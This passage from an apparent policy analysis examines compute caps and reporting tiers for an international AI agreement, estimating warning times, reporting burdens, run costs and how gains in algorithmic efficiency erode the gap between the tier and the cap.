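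Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach the reporting tier and two years to reach the cap. These are the fastest plausible times, because their assumptions amount to 16-bit arithmetic at full utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the same chips would take 18 days to reach the tier and about five years to reach the cap.

MIRI says a two-year run would be "unprecedentedly long and might be detected", but concedes that clusters of 16 H100s are probably too small to monitor reliably. In the 2025 talk, Scher gave a stricter limit of eight H100-equivalents, which would double both times. The later draft leaves open a return to eight.

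The danger is that someone joins many small clusters together. If a hundred could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach the cap in about a week. To prevent this, the draft treats any chips networked to work together as a single cluster, however far apart they are.

### Warning across successive runs

Developers usually build up to very large runs through smaller ones, and this gives the authority a longer kind of warning. Let G be the factor by which a developer's runs grow in a year. A developer that starts at the reporting tier will be running at R × G^t after t years, and reaches the cap when G^t equals the gap. So

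warning time in years = ln g / ln G

Here, every tenfold widening of the gap adds the same amount of warning time, whereas within a single run almost all of the benefit comes from the first factor of 10.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same central figure and adds that if the trend continued until 2030, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. That increase would exceed the widest gap in any of the proposals. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gets a lower rate of 3.5 by fitting a line through twelve leading models from 2012 to 2026. The table also includes a rate of 2.5, which is Epoch AI's figure for annual growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips.

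| Gap | Runs grow 2.5-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 5.0 years | 3.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 4.3 years |

These figures are averages, because runs grow in steps. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, each five times the size of the last. Its first run above the reporting tier could be anywhere from just over R to nearly 5R. If the gap is 2, the cap is at 2R, and there is a 57% chance that this first run would already exceed it, assuming all sizes in that range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The authority would then have no earlier report from this developer.

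A gap at least as large as the biggest step avoids this. More generally, if each run is at most k times the size of the last, then a guarantee of n intervals between the first reported run and the first run over the cap requires

g ≥ k^n

With fivefold yearly steps, a gap of 5 guarantees one year of warning, a gap of 25 guarantees two, and a gap of 125 guarantees three. A gap of 10 therefore guarantees only one year, and a gap of 100 only two.

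How much warning the authority needs depends on what it wants to do. A year is plenty for reading reports and visiting sites, but some precautions take longer. Scher and colleagues think that fitting existing chips with hardware for remote monitoring could take one to two years once the technology exists, provided that the authority already tracks the chips. To finish that work between a developer's first report and the developer's first chance to exceed the cap, the authority would need a gap of up to 25.

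### Why growth may not follow the trend

The trend comes from frontier companies, whose runs already far exceed some of the proposed caps. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft, so such a company could break it without growing at all. Under a cap of 10^27, the same company would already be in the declaration band, a factor of 2 below the cap. At fivefold annual growth it would reach the cap in about five months, and lowering the reporting tier would give no extra warning. The formula with g applies to newcomers that start below the reporting tier. For a developer whose latest run used S, the time left is ln(C/S) / ln G.

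Growth could also slow for reasons unrelated to an agreement. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects developers to find runs of more than about nine months uneconomic, a limit the frontier should reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and the rest of the trend continued, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold, and a gap of 10 would give 2.1 years instead of 1.4. (This assumes "a third" means a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.) Epoch AI also points out that the top companies have been growing faster than the world's total supply of compute. They can do this only until they own a large share of it.

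An agreement would probably slow growth further. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the authority must approve every transfer of AI chips, and the coalition's council can limit how many the world produces. A developer building a bigger cluster would therefore attract attention well before training on it.

A developer could still jump the whole band at once, because the technology doesn't require a run of intermediate size. With 1,000 H100s, it could go from 10^22 to 10^24 by running them for a month instead of seven hours.

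*AI Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that the median notable AI model used 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023 and 3.0 × 10^24 in 2024, a 48-fold increase. Growth in 2025 was only 1.35-fold. With a cap of 10^24 and a gap of 100, the 2023 model would have been reportable and the 2024 model illegal. With a gap of 10, the 2023 model would have been too small to report. These are medians of different sets of models, and the jump partly reflects the arrival of large language models in the data, so it may be that no single developer grew this fast. But the figures are a good reason not to assume that fivefold is the largest possible step. The gap can give some protection against jumps, but prior approval gives much more, because the authority learns of a large run before it starts, regardless of what the developer did last year.

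### Anthropic's safety buffer

Anthropic faced a similar problem when deciding how often to test its own models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pausing training if a model came close to dangerous abilities before the company had suitable safeguards (Anthropic, 2023). Testing a half-trained model is slow, so the model might develop those abilities between tests.

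The company's answer was a buffer: it designed its tests to give a warning before the level of concern, and aimed to set the warning level six times lower. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as FLOP, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. A model that just missed the warning level at one test could reach almost four times that level by the next. The buffer would still leave a factor of 1.5, so training could continue while staff ran the tests. A reporting gap needs the same two allowances, one for growth between reports and one for growth while the authority reacts.

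Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the sixfold buffer after 13 months because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It kept the fourfold trigger for a full assessment but extended the three-month interval to six. According to the company's later account, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. The current version, from July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

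Anthropic's difficulty applies only partly to an international agreement. The company had no reliable way to predict how much more compute would make a model dangerous. Negotiators face the same question when they choose a cap, but once they have chosen it, they can simply calculate the distance from the reporting tier to the cap. The complaint about frequent testing is more worrying, since an authority with a short deadline for every report could read all of them badly.

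### Developers who don't report

A developer that intends to break the cap presumably won't report its run, but the reporting tier still makes that run illegal before it reaches the cap. Without the tier, an inspector who discovered a secret run halfway to the cap would have found something lawful. With a gap of 10, the run is in breach for the last 90% of its length, and the within-run formula gives the time during which discovery is enough to justify a halt. Scher and colleagues strengthen this justification by presuming that anyone who breaks the training rules without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

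How much a wider gap helps depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies have a one in 1,000 chance each day (an invented number) of exposing an illegal training run on 16 H100s, which would take two years to reach the cap. Their chance of exposing it before it reached the cap would be 31% with a gap of 2, 48% with a gap of 10 and 51% with a gap of 100. Again, most of the benefit comes from the first factor of 10.

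Earlier reports can also help against a developer that complied for years and then stopped. The authority would already know where the developer's chips were, what methods it used and roughly how large a run it could manage. The sudden lack of reports would itself be suspicious.

The gap does not help against a country that openly abandons the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a country might use its existing chips to develop superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to respond. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of today's AI.

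## Estimating the reporting load of a wider gap

Lowering the reporting tier gives the authority earlier warning, but it also makes developers report more runs that nobody is worried about. This burden depends on how much more common smaller training runs are. Public data suggest that a hundredfold gap would produce about nine reports for each run that would otherwise exceed the cap, and unpublished experiments could raise that towards 100. The burden also depends on where the two thresholds sit, since a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 and one of 10^25 FLOP about $14 million.

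### Counting the reports

Suppose that lowering a threshold tenfold multiplies the number of runs above it by k. If N runs a year would exceed the cap without an agreement, then k × N runs exceed a threshold ten times lower, and k² × N exceed one a hundred times lower. N of those are above the cap, and the rest are in the declaration band. So a gap of 100 yields k² − 1 reports for each run that would otherwise exceed the cap. For any gap,

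reports per over-cap run = k^(log₁₀ g) − 1

| Gap | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 100 | 8 | 24 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 124 | 999 |

Widening the gap from 10 to 100 multiplies the number of reports by k + 1, which is 4 if k is 3 and 11 if k is 10.

If k is 10, runs become ten times more common with each tenfold decrease in size. Developers would then use as much total compute on runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP as on runs between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. If k is lower, the larger runs account for most of the compute.

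The formula optimistically assumes that the agreement doesn't change what people train below the cap. A developer that had planned a single run of 10^26 FLOP might instead use the same chips for a hundred runs just under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and would have to report every one.

### Estimating k from public data

Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 models, is the obvious source for estimating k. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The ratio of the two counts is 9.8, and the thresholds are two powers of ten apart, so k is the square root of 9.8, or about 3.1. A gap of 100 would yield 8.8 reports per over-cap run.

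The upper count is uncertain. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes, but can't confirm, are below 10^25. If all of them were above it, k would fall to 2.4. The value of k may also vary with scale. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above 10^24 in mid-2025 at between 50 and 100. A count of 100 gives a k of about 3 on both sides of 10^24, while a count of 50 gives 6.5 below it and 1.5 above.

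A bigger problem is that Epoch AI's database can only include announced models, and small models often go unannounced. Of the 324 models, only 156 met Epoch AI's criteria for a "notable" model, such as high cost, many citations or many users. Using only those 156 would give a k of about 2.2.

Developers also train many experimental models that they never release. These would need reports if they crossed the tier, but they rarely appear in public records. Epoch AI also doesn't count further training of an existing model separately. It treats DeepSeek-R1 and the model that DeepSeek built it from as one entry, whereas Scher and colleagues would require a separate report for any further training above 10^22 FLOP.

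If Epoch AI had missed nine out of ten runs above 10^23 but none above 10^25, the true k would be 9.9, and a gap of 100 would produce 97 reports for every run above the cap. Nobody knows what fraction of runs it actually missed. A range of 3 to 10 for k seems reasonable, and the upper half is more likely for Scher and colleagues' band, which starts at 10^22, where runs are cheap and records are poor. Assuming for illustration that 50 runs a year would otherwise exceed their cap, the authority would receive between 400 and 4,950 reports a year.

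### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast model counts for thresholds nearer the frontier. They projected the total compute that the AI industry would use, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges.

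| Training compute above | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Using the medians, k between 10^26 and 10^25 is 3.2 at the end of 2026 and 2.0 two years later. Between 10^27 and 10^26, it falls from 12 to 3 over the same period. The ratio is high near the frontier because so few models exceed the upper line, so the absolute number of reports is more informative for a cap of 10^27.

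The number of reports would be small under Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path*, which both have a declaration band from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. Subtracting each year's medians from the next year's gives about 30 new models in that band in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028. Experiments would add to this, but few developers can afford experiments of 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' band is just as wide but could easily produce a hundred times as many reports.

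Kumar and Manning's forecast is consistent with public records so far. Their median for the end of 2025 was 45 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 32 to 64, and Epoch AI had already found 33 by the middle of that year. There is less evidence for 2026. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data on models above 10^23, marks its 2026 figures as incomplete. As of September 2026, Epoch AI knew of no training run above 10^27. Zero is at the bottom of the forecast range, but the leading companies may have trained models that large without saying so.

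Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with less likely scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Its projection is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but this is weak confirmation because both forecasts rely on the same database.

In both forecasts, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. It would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028.

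### What a run costs, and who would have to report it

The cost of a run is its chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price of a chip. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^22 FLOP takes about 6,900 H100-hours. The table shows costs at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and also at $1 and $4.

| Run (FLOP) | H100-hours | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
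| 10^22 | 6,900 | $7,000 | $14,000 | $28,000 |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $69,000 | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $690,000 | $1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $6.9 million | $14 million | $28 million |
| 10^27 | 690 million | $690 million | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |

The assumed $2 price is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that an H100, with its share of servers and networking, cost between $24,000 and $48,000 to buy in 2023. Spread over four years of constant use, that is $0.70 to $1.40 an hour before electricity, buildings and profit. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* puts the cost of a run of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, somewhat above the table's $140,000.

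A reporting tier of 10^22 FLOP would therefore reach university departments, small firms and some hobbyists who rent chips. Few people would cross it by accident, which is what MIRI intended, but a doctoral student with a modest grant could afford to cross it. The tier would also reach more people over time. Epoch AI expects the computing power that a dollar buys to multiply by about 1.3 each year, which would bring the cost of 10^22 FLOP below $4,000 in five years.

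Most developers at 10^25 FLOP are large companies, but Epoch AI's list of 33 models includes some from Mistral and Inflection, which were both young start-ups when they trained them. Even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP drew complaints. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects and still miss high-performing models.

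### Hours per report

Omaar was responding to a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal contains a rare official estimate of the work that reporting would involve. Companies would have to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second. Each quarter they would email a short notice of their plans for the next six months. The department would reply with detailed questions about security, ownership and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven confirmations in a row.

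The department estimated that reporting would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. If five reported, each would spend 250 hours per report.

Applying the lower figure to single runs gives only a rough sense of scale, because a company would file one quarterly report however many runs it had. Four hundred reports would take developers 33,000 hours a year, the work of about 18 full-time employees. Filing 4,950 reports would take about 230 employees.

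The cost would fall mostly on small developers. At an assumed $100 an hour, 83 hours of work costs $8,300. That adds 60% to the price of a run of 10^22 FLOP but only 0.6% to one of 10^24. A student who had to do two weeks of paperwork for a $14,000 experiment might well give up or, worse, run it without reporting it.

### The authority's share of the work

Officials also have to read the reports. Suppose each report takes two officials two weeks, including a visit, for a total of 20 working days. At 220 working days a year, 400 reports would need 36 officials and 4,950 would need 450. These officials would have to understand AI training well enough to recognise a forbidden technique in somebody else's code, and AI companies pay people with that skill very well.

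Storing the reports creates a security risk. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Scher and colleagues would collect far more, including all the code and data for every reported run, although they would restrict how the authority's staff could use the data. An archive of code and data from several thousand runs would be very useful to anyone planning a secret run, and a leak becomes more likely as more officials gain access.

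Routine reports can also make important ones harder to spot. Suppose that five reports a year describe runs that the authority ought to stop. Its staff always flag those five, but they also wrongly flag 5% of the rest. With 400 reports, they would raise about 20 false alarms, and one flag in five would be real. With 4,950 reports, they would raise nearly 250, and only one flag in 50 would be real. Staff who investigate 49 harmless runs for every dangerous one will probably become less careful.

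Scher and colleagues want routine reports partly so that the authority can follow trends in AI development and adjust the thresholds. But a random sample of full files from small runs would probably serve that purpose nearly as well.

### The American dispute over 10^25

Politicians and companies in the United States spent late 2026 arguing about how far down such duties should reach. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers of the most powerful models should have to test them, publish the results, hire independent evaluators and protect the models from theft. The government could block dangerous releases. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets two conditions, and a developer must meet both to be covered:

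- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report catastrophic risks to it within 72 hours. It also reports that a federal judge would decide whether to stop a release. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the framework.

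David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In further remarks on 30 November, he pointed out that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the compute of leading models, and argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

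The best argument for Sacks's position is that fixed thresholds cover more companies every year. Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the number of models above 10^25 more than doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The revenue condition is also fixed in dollars, so a start-up whose AI revenue began at $50 million and tripled every year would cross it in just over two years. The calculations for small runs also suggest that the concern about fixed costs is sound.

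Anthropic's best argument is that the size condition already protects small developers. When Anthropic published the framework, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed the companies it would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. A start-up could train a model with 10^25 FLOP without taking on any obligations. A low compute line therefore adds little burden, and it leaves room for better algorithms that let developers do more with less compute. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a test of capabilities might eventually be needed. Moving the line to 10^27 would exempt even Grok 4.

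Anthropic has the stronger argument for now, because Sacks's objection works much better against a compute threshold alone than against the two conditions together. But Sacks is right that somebody would have to keep the thresholds up to date. Anthropic has already raised one of them. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, gave a revenue cutoff of around $100 million as an example, a fifth of the current figure.

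### Lightening the load without narrowing the gap

A wide gap creates much less work for developers if they send short notices for small runs and full files only for runs near the cap. If the gap is 100 and full files start at a tenth of the cap, each over-cap run corresponds to k² − k short notices and k − 1 full files, so only one report in k + 1 is a full file. If a notice takes an hour and a full file takes 83, the developers' work falls by 74% when k is 3 and by 90% when k is 10. The notice could give the developer's name, the location of the chips, the planned FLOP and the dates, so a thief would also have much less to steal.

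The authority would no longer see the code used in small runs. This matters a lot under Scher and colleagues' draft, which relies on inspections of reported runs to find forbidden research, but much less under an agreement that limits only compute.

Batch reports suit laboratories that do many similar experiments, because a developer could list 200 of them in one quarterly table instead of filing 200 forms. But a run that began the day after a filing could go unreported for three months, and 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The Commerce Department proposed to address this delay by having developers report their plans six months ahead, but researchers often decide on experiments a few days ahead. It would be safer to allow batch reports only for runs that stop at or below a tenth of the cap, and to require separate notice of larger runs.

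Conditions on developer size are common in American bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these bills often combine a high compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue, whereas the EU uses a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models individually. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a revenue threshold in another federal draft, the Great American AI Act. A revenue test alone would miss a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. The FRONTIER Act also counts development spending, regardless of how the company classifies it in its accounts, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

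Exempting small developers is much riskier under a low cap than under a high one. Anyone with $1.4 million can reach a cap of 10^24, so an exemption for companies below Anthropic's limits would remove most of the reports that the agreement is meant to collect. A cap of 10^27 makes the exemption safer because large runs below it are expensive. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of more than about 7 × 10^26 FLOP costs over $1 billion, so a developer that paid for one within a year would lose the exemption anyway. Even under a low cap, a size condition could excuse small developers from full files in the lower part of the band if they sent notices.

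Exemptions for named uses, such as weather forecasting or medical imaging, would remove reports about models that seem unlikely to become dangerous. But these uses are hard to define. Kumar and Manning note that it is unclear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose AI cover image and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. A field that sounds harmless can also contain dangerous models. The US executive order behind the Commerce Department's rule set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. A developer could also label a general model as medical, and the authority would discover this only by looking at the data. It would be wise to keep the one-hour notice even for exempt uses, so that the authority could ask about large increases in compute, such as a hospital's new imaging model using a hundred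 times as much as its last one.

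## Measuring how algorithmic efficiency erodes a fixed gap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP and the reporting tier at 10^22 FLOP, the capability that negotiators wanted to prevent will come within reach of runs below the cap, and later of runs too small to report. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for that capability falls from the cap to the reporting tier in about four years with this gap of 100, and in about two years with a gap of 10. Most published estimates put the yearly gain between a factor of 2 and a factor of 6, and the evidence that companies released in late 2026 is too incomplete to show whether the rate has risen.

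### How long a fixed gap lasts

Algorithmic efficiency, a, is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. Suppose that negotiators set the cap at exactly the compute that a dangerous capability requires with the methods known when they sign. After t years, a developer needs only C / a^t. That amount is below the cap almost immediately, and it falls below the reporting tier once a^t exceeds g. So

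years until an unreported run can reach the capability = ln g / ln a

| Gap | a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 17.0 years | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3 years |

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a gap of 100 and an a of 3, a capability that took 10^24 FLOP at signing needs 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 1.2 × 10^22 after four. A couple of months later, it needs less than the reporting tier of 10^22 FLOP, so nobody has to report it. After four years, a developer who stays just under the cap can do what would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP at signing.

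The protection left during those four years depends on the authority's powers. Under a licensing rule, officials can refuse a dangerous run in the declaration band if they recognise it. If developers only have to report how much compute a run uses, anyone who does so can lawfully train the dangerous model within the first year.

Negotiators are unlikely to set the cap at exactly the right level. If the capability needs m times as much compute as the cap allows, it comes within the cap after ln m / ln a years and drops below the reporting tier after ln(m × g) / ln a years. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about four times as much compute as MIRI's proposed cap allows. If a is 3, developers could match it within that cap after 15 months, and after five and a half years they could do so without filing a report. Nobody knows m for a superintelligence, and if it is less than 1, the cap was too high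 from the beginning. MIRI also expects one or two years to pass before an agreement takes effect, and efficiency gains at this rate would reduce any margin by a factor of 3 to 9 in that time.

Efficiency gains help hidden developers too. If a is 3, a training run that would take 16 H100s two years if started at signing would take 81 days if started two years later. A developer who spent the first year collecting better methods and then began training would finish about four months before one who started at once.

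### The historical estimate

The usual figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published test results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Each result measured how well a model predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They then fitted an equation of this form:

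L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. N_eff is the model's number of parameters and D_eff is the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's publication date. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. The equation therefore treats a newer model like a larger one trained on more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so adding the growth rates of the two factors gives the growth rate of effective compute.

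Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this equation. Under their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That corresponds to a = 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, 2 to 6. A gap of 100 is 6.6 halvings, so it would last 4.7 years on the central estimate, with a range of 2.5 to 7.9 years. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar median halving time but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Over that interval, the same gap would last between ten months and nearly ten years.

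Researchers tended to adopt better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so their estimate leaves out everything developers have since learned about improving a model after that stage. It does include gains from better training data, because their method can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. This hardly matters for judging a gap, since both let a developer do more with fewer FLOP.

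A bigger worry is that the gains may not carry over to small runs. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They warn that modern methods might not let a very small model match a very large one, although the erosion formula assumes they would.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by replacing the components of a small modern language model with older ones and measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other papers' estimates for better data and other techniques, they got a total gain of about 76 times at very small scales.

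They then compared LSTMs with Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this pattern to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move to Transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, though, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

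If algorithms improve slowly at small scales, a fixed gap should last longer. A 76-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold gap would last more than 11 years. But that rate applies to runs of around 10^15 FLOP, ten million times smaller than the reporting tier MIRI proposes. For runs near that tier, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 2.1-fold gain a year. Scale dependence is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect slow erosion between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and weaker still between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

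Their work also shows that the measured value of a depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient technique, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them increases with size. The same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so measured against them the growth rate is zero. An authority that wants to know how much of its gap is left should compare new methods with those in use when the cap was set, at the sizes of run that the agreement covers.

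### Newer estimates

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a 3x annual gain in algorithmic efficiency for its forecasts, but cites a 2025 estimate of about 6x for modern models. MIRI likewise says that recent data appear to show a "much faster" trend than 3x a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, including one based on prices. For openly released models, the cost of getting a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has been falling by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. However, this is the cost of running a model, which developers can cut without making training cheaper.

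*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a method closer to the definition of *a*. It puts models on a common capability scale, finds the first model to reach a given level, and looks for later models that reached the same level with less training compute. The method captures improvements from every stage of training, but it requires reliable figures for training compute, which the leading companies usually keep secret.

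| Estimate | a | Life of a gap of 10 | Life of a gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2 | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 2025 estimate for modern models | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Averages like these hide sudden jumps. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That would have closed a tenfold gap in one step. Reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, but a cap on training compute doesn't limit that.

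### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that seemed to show progress speeding up sharply. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. As a first step, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of its code.

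The measure is log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives the right token a 50% chance scores 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it a 90% chance scores 0.11.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

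Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when it uses better algorithms, and the relationship between loss and effective compute isn't a straight line, so it would be wrong to conclude that a has risen sevenfold. If, for illustration, a tenfold increase in effective compute lowers this measure by 0.15, a fall of 0.156 in a year means that effective compute grew elevenfold. If OpenAI also used five times as much physical compute, a was only 2.2. But if a tenfold increase lowers the measure by just 0.05, the same fall means 1,300 times as much effective compute, and with the same fivefold growth in physical compute, a was about 260. That is hard to believe, but the record doesn't exclude it. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP, which would greatly narrow the range of possible values.

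There is also a fairly mundane explanation for the change of pace. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research and a stock of unused computing power took effect almost at once. The record fits this account quite well, since Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. From late 2022 to November 2026, the average fall is about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the slow rate.

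Mowshowitz also mentions possible problems with the data. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the early part of the record, and the company admits that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Measures of what the finished models can do have not jumped in the same way, which matters most for a compute agreement. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a research note in which METR tries to explain why two capability indices stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. A gap erodes when dangerous capabilities take less compute to achieve,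 and a lower loss is at best indirect evidence of that.

### What loss leaves out

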